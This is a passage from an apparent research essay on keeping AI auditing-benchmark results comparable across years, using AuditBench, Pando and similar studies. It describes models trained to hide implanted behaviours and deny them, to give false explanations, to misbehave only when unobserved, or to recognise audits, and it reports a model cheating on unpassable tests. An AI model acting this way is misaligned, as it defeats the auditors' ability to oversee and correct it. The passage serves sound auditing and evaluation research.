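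TREC is an encouraging precedent with two limits. The evidence comes from one system, SMART, although Voorhees and Harman consider it representative because other leading systems performed about as well. Also, nobody wrote the search questions to defeat SMART, whereas a red team may design its targets to defeat the auditors' favourite tools.

After fixing the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues released the result as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958 and no agent moved more than three places, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points. Much of the change came from five tasks whose checking programs had been rejecting valid solutions, which is the same kind of fault as a grader that ignores good evidence.

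A formula converts the 19 agents' old scores into new ones fairly well. The new score is about 1.04 times the old score plus 2.1 points, so an agent with 50% on the old version should get about 54% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored more than 7 points above its predicted value, and the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them helped strong agents and did little for agents that rarely solved hard tasks. Repairing a target or grader in an auditing series could easily help the best auditors most too. Organisers should therefore run the auditors they care about on both versions instead of relying on an average conversion.

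TREC found something similar with its graders. When the organisers collected a second set of human judgements about which documents were relevant, the comparison between search systems stayed stable. So changing the test or the grader often moves all the scores but leaves the competitors in the same order. A stable order helps someone choosing between two tools this year, but it helps much less with a yearly trend, which compares the level of one year's scores with another's.

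Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, each tied to exact versions of its tasks, with a public record of every change. For an auditing game, the release number should cover the targets, comparison models, reference auditor, budget and grader. Whenever any of these changes, the organisers run the old and new setups on the same targets in the same round, and use the difference between the two scores to measure the break in the trend.

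One such comparison is enough to join the two halves of a trend line, but it won't show which change caused the gap. If the auditor's model, the scaffold and the grader all change together, the organisers can separate their effects by making one change at a time. They first mark the old reports with the new grader, then run the old model in the new scaffold, and finally switch to the new model. The measured effect of each change may depend on the order, because changes can interact. For example, a slow scaffold hurts results far more under a tight budget than under a generous one.

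Anthropic could still do this for the March 2025 target if it can still run the July 2025 agent. It would give that agent and the Sonnet 4.6 agent the same tools and training data, and have one grader mark both sets of reports. At success rates near 13%, it would need about 350 runs of each agent to measure the difference to within five percentage points. Because all 700 runs would use one target, they could not show whether the newer agent is also better at finding other hidden behaviours.

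## Controlling how the hidden behaviour is implanted

Even if the auditor, budget and grader stay the same, scores will change when red teams train their targets differently. Organisers therefore need to know how large this effect is and whether they can correct for it.

### How much difficulty varies in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench so that each of its 14 behaviours appears in targets made in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, appear only when a relevant subject comes up. The main targets are all built on Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. There is also a set built on a smaller model.

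The behaviour was implanted in half of the targets by training them on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows it and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. These targets saw no demonstrations at this stage, but they learned to act as the documents described.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. In their March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for conversation-trained ones. They used two kinds of training to suppress these confessions. In both, an automated questioner extracted confessions and another model rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. The weaker kind trained the target to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger kind, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO),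 also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Both included 1,000 conversations that show the behaviour, so that the target would keep it while learning to hide it.

Combining 14 behaviours with two implanting methods and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 targets. Every combination of implanting method and concealment training is used with all 14 behaviours, so none can look easier just because it was given easier behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each target 16 times with each of 13 tool sets, which makes 896 audits per tool set. The agent could write up to 25,000 tokens per audit before submitting ten guesses, and a second model checked whether any guess was right.

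Document-trained targets with the weaker concealment were the easiest, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tool sets. Conversation-trained targets with the stronger concealment were the hardest, at 22.2%. This 29-point gap is wider than the 22.5-point gap between the agent with plain chat and the agent with its best tool, so a red team could change the score more by switching recipes than the auditors could by switching tools.

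The document-trained targets were easier to audit only partly because they confessed more readily. After the stronger concealment training, the March confession rates were about 2% for document-trained targets and 1% for conversation-trained ones, yet the document-trained targets were still much easier to audit. Equalising confession rates would therefore not have made the two kinds of target equally difficult.

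The success rates here come from the latest version of the paper, which differs slightly from the March post. Plain chat, for example, now has a success rate of 35.5% instead of about 37%. The latest version also describes a bug in the data for the stronger concealment training. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply belonged, so affected targets sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's response to it. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and reran every experiment.

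They were right to do so, but as a result "AuditBench" can refer to two different sets of weights, and anyone running a series has to record which set they used.

### Why the best tool depends on the type of target

Some of the strongest tools exploit how the red team trained the target. With text completion, for example, the auditor gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat formatting. This works particularly well on document-trained targets, which first learned their behaviour from raw text.

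Another tool has the target write the user's side of a conversation. In one AuditBench behaviour, the target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour with plain chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a second model supplied varied starting points and the target wrote the user's messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained target and all 16 on a conversation-trained one.

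This auditing method is clever, but it depends on the target reproducing some of its training data. If next year's red team implanted the same favouritism with data that rarely mentioned the user's employer, the tool might find nothing.

The best white-box tool was an activation oracle, a separate model that answers questions about activations in ordinary language. On document-trained targets with the weaker concealment, it beat plain chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. It raised success on the target opposed to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. White-box tools were less useful on targets that were conversation-trained or had the stronger concealment. On targets with both, they often just distracted the agent.

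Some of the drop on strongly concealed targets could also have occurred because the tools were not tuned for them. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, all of which had the weaker concealment.

The ranking of auditing tools also depends on the hidden behaviour. Giving the agent summaries from Petri, the automated auditor, left its overall success rate about the same as with plain chat, but changed which behaviours it found. With Petri, it did better on behaviours that develop over several turns, such as growing more excitable, but missed some that it would have caught with plain chat. A yearly series that dropped its multi-turn behaviours would therefore make Petri look worse even if Petri had not changed.

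### Matching the strength of the behaviour

AuditBench doesn't rule out that these differences may arise just because the easy targets show their behaviour more often. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every target showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model, but they didn't make the four types equally strong.

Szablewski and colleagues did try to equalise strength in *The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026 and expanded in October. They used seven methods to implant each of three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

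Six of the methods add a round of training to a finished model. The training data can be conversations, documents, or pairs of replies in which one is marked as better (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and each type can be used alone or mixed half and half with unrelated material. The seventh method, integrated DPO, changes an earlier stage of training instead. The researchers took the roughly 378,000 preference pairs that OLMo 2's developers had used in that stage, changed or added pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of the total, and reran the whole stage. The model therefore learns the behaviour along with everything else it learns in that stage.

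To match the strength of the behaviour across targets, the researchers measured how often each target showed it on prompts meant to trigger it, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data. The amount of data needed varied widely between methods. For the false cake facts in OLMo 2, the six add-on methods used between 960 and 13,504 training examples. On 435 fresh prompts, nearly all the targets showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The exceptions were the document-trained cake targets, which showed it in about 24% of replies, compared with 31% for the integrated version.

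White-box results still varied greatly. One of the tools, the logit lens, converts a model's activations into the words they would predict. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between the activations of each target and those of the original model. At the last layer, words related to submarines received 3.4% of the probability for the integrated target and 68.7% for a target trained only on conversations showing the behaviour, even though the two targets brought up submarines about equally often, in 81% and 75% of replies.

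Integrated targets were usually among the hardest for activation oracles and for steering, which adds the activation difference back into the model to exaggerate what training changed. Otherwise, the methods' order of difficulty was mostly inconsistent across behaviours. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect on difficulty. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

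Targets implanted with the same method can still differ in difficulty. When the researchers regenerated the submarine data with a language model instead of adapting existing data, the new targets were generally harder to interpret, even though the behaviour, training method and strength were the same. Shuffling the order of the training data changed little, which is reassuring for anyone who has to rebuild a target. But the researchers tested shuffling only on the cake targets, where most tools did poorly anyway, so the results had less room to vary.

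The effect of the implanting method also depends on what the auditors can access. For the Italian food targets, activation oracles gave very different results across methods when they could compare the target with the original model, and roughly constant results when they couldn't. Withdrawing the original model would lower the scores and could also remove most of the differences between methods.

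These experiments measured how well an AI investigator could identify a behaviour from a tool's output, or how many relevant words the output contained. They did not include full audits, in which an agent could question the target and follow up leads. The models were also tiny by current standards. The twentyfold difference therefore does not imply a twentyfold difference in audit success, but it does show that matching strength is not enough to make two targets equally difficult.

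Matching is still worthwhile, because without it nobody can tell whether this year's targets are harder to find or just misbehave less often. Organisers should also measure how often the behaviour appears in unrelated conversations. Szablewski and colleagues excluded the document-trained submarine targets from their main results because an AI investigator could often guess the behaviour from the OLMo versions' ordinary replies. Those targets showed the behaviour on only 1% to 2% of unrelated prompts, but that may have been enough for the investigator to guess it.

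### Targets that explain themselves

Red teams can also change whether a target tells the truth about its own behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) isolated this factor by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule. For example, a model might see ten attributes of a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decide whether to buy it using a rule based on only one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain each decision truthfully, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a confident false explanation based on attributes that the rule didn't use.

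An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. Depending on the condition, it also received the output of one tool for the same ten cases. The black-box tool started the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then let the model continue. The average accuracies were:

| Given to the agent besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
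|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Gradients and relevance patching were the only white-box tools that reliably helped. Gradients measure how much the model's decision would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Circuit tracing, which is meant to reconstruct the steps leading to an output, did no better than having no tool.

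Zhong and colleagues also examined what explained the variation in the tools' scores. In the car-buying models, whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but less than 3% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which attribute was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

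Relevance patching, the best white-box method, is 2.4 points less accurate than the best black-box method when the models explain themselves truthfully, but 3.3 points more accurate when they give no explanations and 3.7 points more accurate when their explanations are false. These gaps are small, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, but the pattern makes sense. If red teams use honest targets one year and deceptive ones the next, interpretability will appear to have overtaken questioning, even if the tools and the complexity of the rules stay the same.

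The complexity of the rule also affects what a score can show. Most agents were already above 90% with rules that used one attribute, while all the main methods scored between 57% and 61% with four attributes, not far above guessing. Relevance patching had little room to help at either end. On the four-attribute rules, it added only 3.6 points to accuracy when models gave no explanations, but a separate score for naming the right attributes rose by 22.7 points. An auditing game could similarly give partial credit for finding the subject of a hidden behaviour, which would show progress on hard targets before auditors can solve them completely.

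*Pando* is a tightly controlled experiment, which makes it artificial. The attributes have labels, the rules are simple, and the agent can't choose which cases to examine, so the exact gains probably won't carry over to open-ended audits. The comparison across explanations is the useful part for an organiser, and it is a reason to record what each target was trained to say about itself, along with the behaviour and implanting method.

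### Reweighting the score to a fixed mix

A yearly average combines all these types, so it changes whenever their proportions change. Take AuditBench's two extremes. If 80% of one year's targets are of the easiest type and 20% of the hardest, the expected average is

0.8 × 51.3% + 0.2 × 22.2% = 45.5%.

If the proportions are reversed the next year, it is

0.2 × 51.3% + 0.8 × 22.2% = 28.0%.

The score falls by 17.5 points although the auditors are exactly as good as before on both types.

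The fix is to publish a success rate for each type, then combine the rates using the same weights every year. Demographers do this when they compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations. With equal weights, the combined success rate in the example is 36.8% in both years, which correctly shows no change.

The choice of weights still matters when auditors improve more on one type than another. Suppose that in the second year they reach 55% on the easy type and 30% on the hard type. The raw average is 35%, down more than ten points from the first year. With reweighting, the average rises instead, by 4.5 points on the first year's mix and 7 points on the second's. Both figures are valid, so the organisers should choose the weights before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick the more flattering number.

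When the measure is uplift, whether a tool appears to help can depend on how the target types are weighted. AuditBench's white-box tools raised success by 6.7 points on the easiest type and lowered it by 3.8 on the hardest. The average is a gain of 4.6 points if 80% of the targets are easy, but a loss of 1.7 if 80% are hard. A single weighted figure would hide the most useful finding, which is that the tools' effect depends on the target type, so the separate rates need to appear beside it.

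Reweighting also makes the score less precise when a type has few targets. Suppose success rates vary between targets of the same type with a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible when auditors nearly always solve some targets and almost never solve others. In a year with 4 easy and 16 hard targets, the raw average has a standard error of about 8 points. Reweighting so that easy targets count for 80% of the score raises the standard error to about 14 points, because the four easy targets determine most of the score. More runs on the same four targets won't help much. It is better to require a minimum number of each type every year, and to spread the behaviours across types as AuditBench does.

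The method assumes that a type stays equally difficult from year to year. The regenerated submarine data showed that a label like "document-trained" is too broad to ensure this. Organisers should define a type by its full recipe, including how the red team generated the data, how much unrelated material it added, how strongly the target shows the behaviour, and what concealment training the target received. If any of these changes substantially, it is safer to treat the result as a new type.

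Reweighting fails when a new type of target is introduced, because there is no earlier success rate to compare with. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, used distillation, training fresh models on the replies of targets that already had a behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these distilled models, compared with 41.1% on targets trained by the original methods. If distilled models were introduced next year and made up half of the targets, the average would fall to about 29%, and no choice of weights could separate the new method's difficulty from a change in the auditors.

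The organisers could leave the new type out of the trend. The remaining comparison would be sound, but it would cover a shrinking share of what red teams do, and if every red team moved to distillation there would be nothing left to compare. Assigning the new type last year's rate for the most similar old type is worse, because it assumes what the organisers need to measure. To measure it, they have to run an old auditor on the new targets.

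### The objection that implanted behaviours are artificial

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the series measures anything important. Developers worry about faults that arise by themselves during training, and no red team knows how to imitate one convincingly. On this view, careful control of the implanting method makes the measurement more precise without making it relevant to those faults.

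Decent evidence supports the objection. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their targets are narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerge more diffusely. They cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. Integrated targets tend to be harder to interpret, which also suggests that add-on training leaves unusually clear traces. The best results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally required a copy of the model from before the behaviour was implanted, which auditors of a real model often won't have.

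Zhong and colleagues reply that failures on artificial targets are still informative. If a tool can't find a simple planted rule under favourable conditions, it is unlikely to find a subtler fault in a real model. This is a good argument about tools that read a model's internals, but it doesn't cover every kind of audit. AuditBench's hardest targets were trained specifically not to confess. Without such training, a fault that arises by accident might show up in ordinary conversation and be easier to find. Results on implanted behaviours can therefore overstate or understate how well auditors would do on real faults.

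The objection therefore applies most strongly to reading the score as a detection rate for real models, and less to the trend. Auditors who improve from 22% to 40% on the same hard targets have become better at something, but that skill might not transfer if the improvement comes from recognising traces of fine-tuning. For example, a tool that got better each year at making targets recite their training documents would keep raising the score without helping auditors find a fault that no document describes.

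Organisers can test for this by including targets whose training leaves fewer of those traces. Integrated training is the most realistic method, but it is expensive and requires the developer's original training data. Distillation is much cheaper. When the teachers had learned from preference pairs in a separate round of training, the distilled models were at least as hard for activation oracles as the integrated targets. If a new tool helps on add-on, integrated and distilled targets, it probably isn't just detecting one training method. If it helps only on document-trained targets, the organisers should say so and not count the gain as general progress in auditing.

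Integrated and distilled targets are still artificial, since someone chose the behaviour and implanted it. But artificiality is a much more serious problem for a series that uses only one implanting method, because scores would rise in the same way whether auditors were getting better at auditing or only at detecting that method.

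## Carrying the comparison over to larger models

Even a red team that keeps its recipes unchanged will eventually have to apply them to a new base model. AuditBench's main targets use Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, and each year success on that model becomes weaker evidence about the models developers are about to release. Organisers can replace the base model and keep results comparable from year to year, but they need one round in which auditors work on both the old and new models.

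### What changes with the base model

The same training can produce a stronger behaviour in one model than in another. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, reran AuditBench's document training for four of its behaviours on Llama 3.3 70B and on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. An AI grader scored how strongly the resulting targets showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100. Before any concealment training, the average was 74.6 for Llama and 60.9 for Qwen. The unmodified models scored 27.2 and 24.5, so most of the gap came from how the two models responded to the training.

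The order reversed when Nutter and colleagues applied the same documents through a method they call grafting. They trained an early version of each model, from before its developer taught it to act as an assistant, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The grafted Llama targets averaged 42.5 and the grafted Qwen targets 53.6. So an organiser can't assume that larger models pick up implanted behaviours more readily, or correct for size with a fixed percentage. Concealment training then almost eliminated the gap between grafted and ordinary Llama targets, perhaps because the concealment data included some demonstrations of the behaviour.

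A newer base model may also write out long reasoning before it answers. Qwen 3 14B can do this, but Llama 3.3 has no such mode. Auditors who see the reasoning have an extra place to look for the hidden behaviour, so the simplest fair comparison is to switch reasoning off and measure its effect in a separate set of audits. Longer replies from the target also give the auditor more evidence without using up its token limit, because AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens per audit excludes whatever the tools return.

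### AuditBench on two base models

Sheshadri and colleagues made Qwen 3 14B versions of their targets with the same data and methods they used for the Llama ones. In an appendix, they report that the Qwen targets show their behaviours and, after concealment training, rarely confess to them. This shows that the recipes work on a second base model. However, they report no audits of the Qwen targets, so their results don't show whether a Qwen target is easier or harder to audit than its Llama counterpart.

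A stricter check suggests that the Qwen versions would need more work before anyone compared them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted clear examples for testing a new auditing method, so they screened 13 of the Qwen targets against preset criteria. A target had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than unmodified Qwen, by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 targets passed.

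Flattery and self-promotion were among the six that failed, although AuditBench's agent reliably found both on Llama through ordinary chat. The training may have worked less well on Qwen, or unmodified Qwen may already flatter people so much that the target doesn't stand out. Kane and colleagues also used their own prompts and grader, so their result doesn't contradict the AuditBench appendix. But it means that an organiser who ran the same auditor on all the Llama and Qwen targets today would partly be measuring how well the training had instilled each behaviour.

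Even well-matched targets on these two models couldn't isolate the effect of size. Llama 3.3 70B is older than Qwen 3 14B as well as larger, and the two come from different companies, which trained them on different data and by different methods. If the Llama targets were harder to audit, the cause could be their size, Meta's training, or a tool that suits Qwen better. A claim about size requires several models from one family. A series can still use such a pair to measure the effect of replacing one specific model with another, which is enough to continue its trend.

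No 2026 study appears to have measured audit success on the same implanted behaviours, at matched strength, across several sizes of one model family. The closest is *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen 3, using the same categories of implanted behaviour, and tested them on held-out targets. The rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

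On this evidence, larger targets revealed no more without a tool but were much easier to audit with the right one. However, a self-description is not a full audit, and the behaviours may not have been equally strong at each size. In this recipe, the base model writes its own training examples for most behaviours, so the larger models may have learned from better examples.

### An overlap year, step by step

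To replace a base model, the organisers need to build a second set of targets and audit both sets in the same round:

1. The red team implants the same behaviours in the old and new base models, using the same data and the same implanting and concealment methods.
2. The organisers measure how often each target shows its behaviour on fresh prompts, and run the unmodified models on the same prompts. The red team adjusts the amount of training until each pair matches to within, say, five percentage points.
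3. The organisers put the same probing questions to both targets in a pair, and the red team adjusts the concealment training until their confession rates match. It then rechecks the strength of the behaviour, which this training may have changed.
4. The toolmakers refit every white-box tool to each base model, under a training budget and a test of quality that the organisers set in advance.
5. The same auditors investigate both sets with the same time limits, access and grader.
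6. The organisers publish the results for each behaviour and tool, and only then retire the old base model. They keep its weights in case they need to repeat the comparison.

Matching may remove real differences between models. If larger models naturally learn to conceal a behaviour better, equalising the confession rates hides that. The red team should therefore also keep the targets that the unadjusted recipe produced on the new model, and have the auditors investigate them. The matched pairs show whether the new base model is harder to audit when behaviour and concealment are equally strong, while the unadjusted targets show how much harder the audit becomes in practice when a red team moves to the new model without changing its recipe.

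AuditBench's 56 targets need 896 audits for each set of tools, so a full overlap on two base models needs 1,792 per set, before adding any unadjusted versions. Using fewer behaviours would reduce the number of audits but make the comparison much less precise. If the change in success rate between base models varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average change over 14 behaviours is uncertain by about 17 points in either direction. Extra runs on the same targets would barely reduce that uncertainty.

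Red teams can already use these recipes on much larger models. Nutter and colleagues implanted AuditBench's animal-welfare behaviour in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. They implanted only one behaviour in one training run, so the result shows that this can be done at that scale but gives little evidence about how hard such models are to audit.

### Refitting the white-box tools

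Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong, because a badly fitted tool produces the same result as a harder target. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually trained the natural language autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through a model, but on the March 2025 target, only the version trained just before the middle picked up the concept of reward models.

Suppose an organiser moves to a new base model and fits the autoencoder to a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, because that worked last year. If the useful information is now nearer the middle, the agents will miss it and the success rate will fall. The organiser could easily conclude that objectives are harder to find in larger models, when the only problem is the choice of layer.

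Other tools have the same weakness. AuditBench's white-box tools read Llama's activations at layers 40 and 50 out of 80, but Qwen 3 14B has only 40 layers. Converting the layer number into a proportion is not a safe fix. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found that the layer that best separates test prompts from ordinary ones was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 2% of the way through the 14-billion version.

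The toolmakers should therefore try several layers on each base model, or build tools that read many layers at once. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes six targets, each with a secret word. An autoencoder trained at layer 24 recovered the words more reliably when it read earlier layers, and a version that read layers 8 to 35 together was more sensitive to these targets.

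Settings other than layer choice may also need changing. The auditing method that Kane and colleagues were testing trains a small, random part of a target's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A target that already has the behaviour picks it up faster. The method fails if it trains too few weights for the target to learn anything, or so many that every model learns quickly. The best range was about 3–10% for most behaviours in their own 8-billion-parameter targets, and 10–20% for the 14-billion-parameter AuditBench targets. The behaviours also differed, so these figures don't establish a rule about size, but they show why last year's setting may fail.

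Toolmakers also improve their methods from year to year, which can hide a change in difficulty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised an activation oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, without using more training text. They changed the training data, the layers and the way they fed activations into the oracle. If an organiser used the better oracle for the new base model and the original for the old one, the new targets would look easier than they are. Both base models therefore need tools made by the same recipe. To measure the improvement in the recipe, an organiser can run the old and new recipes on both models.

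Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, suggest a fair way to choose settings. At each level of access, data and compute, they try a range of designs and keep the best score. That score is a lower bound, since an untried design might do better. An organiser can apply the same rule to both base models by trying the same number of settings for each tool, on development targets that the auditors won't face in the scored round.

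The budget also needs a precise definition. Processing a token of training text takes about five times as much computation on a 70-billion-parameter model as on a 14-billion one, so equal computation would give the larger model's tool only a fifth of the text. Equal text is probably fairer. The toolmakers can then double the amount of text for both models, and if only the larger model's tool keeps improving, the original budget was too small for it. Refitting can take a lot of computation. The main training stage of an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors, so trying five layers would take about 2,900 processor-hours. One autoencoder per base model may be enough, because they found that an autoencoder usually still works on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

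Researchers can test whether a tool works on a new base model, without involving any hidden behaviour, by checking whether its descriptions reveal things they already know, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. They should not judge quality by whether the tools find the implanted behaviours equally often, because tuning the tools until they did would erase the difference that the overlap is supposed to measure. The measure that the tool optimises in training is not enough either. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the ones for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of this kind.

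### Targets that recognise a test

A larger model may also be better at recognising an audit. A target that suspects it is being audited could behave well until the audit ends, so that neither a good tool nor a persistent auditor would reveal much of the behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this ability, called evaluation awareness, grows with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a steady increase across 15 models ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but it excluded the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous.

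Manek included Qwen, testing six sizes of Qwen 2.5 alongside three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek scored each model on how well its activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen 2.5 the score rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and rose again to 0.75 at 14 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. These models are fairly small and old, and information that researchers can read from a model's activations may not affect what the model does. Still, the results are a good reason to measure evaluation awareness on each new base model instead of predicting it from size.

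Auditors who read only what the target writes can miss signs that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in Claude Opus 4.6, using both its written output and an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. The descriptions showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a suspicion in writing. The 5% threshold is only slightly above the 4% rate in real coding sessions, and the rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. The rates are therefore useful for comparing one set of audits with another, but not for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

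Organisers can also measure how realistic the audits are. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), an AI judge saw pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and had to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In the main experiment, the automated auditor Petri gave a coding assistant a bug to fix, with a test that no honest solution could pass. The win rate was 4.6% when Petri had to invent the whole environment and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

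The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the tests about as often in the more realistic audits as in the others. In a repeat with the older Sonnet 3.7, cheating was slightly more common in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide. There is good evidence that real materials make audits more convincing, but little so far that this changes what auditors find. An auditing series should report the win rate alongside its success rate, but it has no basis yet for adjusting one by the other.

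Some behaviours are hard to test realistically whatever materials the auditor has. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was close to zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. If a series includes behaviours that appear only in dramatic situations, evaluation awareness will probably distort those results first. This is another reason to publish the overlap results by behaviour.

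The win rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Kissane and colleagues found that judges differed widely in how well they detected audits, while changing the target made little difference in the one scenario they tried. Organisers should therefore use the same judge for both base models. They should also give the same pairs to each unmodified base model, because a new model may detect clues that an older judge misses.

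A red team can make some targets depend less on this ability by giving them an explicit trigger. Kane and colleagues trained five Qwen 3 8B targets to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks appeared to reveal the hidden behaviours no more often in these targets than in matched models that didn't have them. A target like this behaves well under apparent oversight because the red team trained it to, so its difficulty should depend less on how well the base model spots tests. Implanting the same trigger in both base models would give the organisers a useful comparison with targets that have no trigger.

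### Larger targets and stronger auditors

The auditor is usually an AI model too, and organisers will be tempted to upgrade it at the same time as the base model. They can upgrade both in one round if the old and new auditors each investigate both sets of targets. Suppose the old auditor's success rate falls from 36% on the old base model to 26% on the new one, and the new auditor's falls from 55% to 52%. On the new base model, the new auditor scores 26 points higher than the old one, but comparing the old auditor on the old model with the new auditor on the new model would show a gain of only 16 points.

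In this invented example, the old auditor's score falls by ten points with the new base model, and the new auditor's by only three. Something similar could happen in practice, because a stronger auditor can disguise its tests better. When Kissane and colleagues had different models run audits of ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5. A target that recognises the weaker auditor's tests might not recognise the stronger one's, so the organisers can't measure the drop in score with one auditor and apply it to all of them.

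White-box tools can also become more capable as the target grows. A natural language autoencoder starts out as copies of the model it will describe. An introspection adapter relies on the target to put its own behaviour into words, which may be why the adapters worked so much better on the larger Qwen models. Auditors who use only black-box tools provide a check. If they succeed equally often on both base models, and the white-box uplift rises even though the toolmakers used the same recipe for both, the extra uplift comes from the new base model rather than from a better tool design.

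## Linking one year's difficulty to the next

An overlap round works well while the same auditors can investigate all the old and new targets. After several years that takes a lot of work, and some of the old auditors will no longer be available. School examiners can't ask this year's pupils to sit every past paper either, so they repeat a few old questions in each new test and use the answers to put both tests on one scale. An auditing series can do the same with anchor targets, which auditors investigate in two or more years.

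### The Rasch model

Around 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed what is still the simplest model for this kind of linking. It gives each auditor an ability, θ, and each target a difficulty, b. The chance that the auditor succeeds in a single run is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

The chance of success depends only on the gap between the auditor's ability and the target's difficulty. An auditor succeeds half the time on a target whose difficulty equals the auditor's ability, 73% of the time on a target one unit easier, and 27% of the time on a target one unit harder. Each one-unit drop in difficulty multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7.

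Working in these units avoids a problem with percentages, where the same improvement in ability can produce very different gains on different targets. An auditor that improves by 0.8 units goes from a 50% to a 69% success rate on a target that used to match its ability, but only from 1.8% to 3.9% on a target four units harder.

Organisers estimate auditors' abilities and targets' difficulties together, by finding the values that best fit a table of successes and failures. Many pairings of auditor and target can be missing from the table, as long as some auditors or targets appear in more than one year.

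The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 AI benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to zero and measured everything else from there. An auditing series could instead set zero each year at the ability of that year's auditor. This is convenient within a year, but the same target then gets a different number the next year.

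Here is an invented example with one auditor a year and three anchors:

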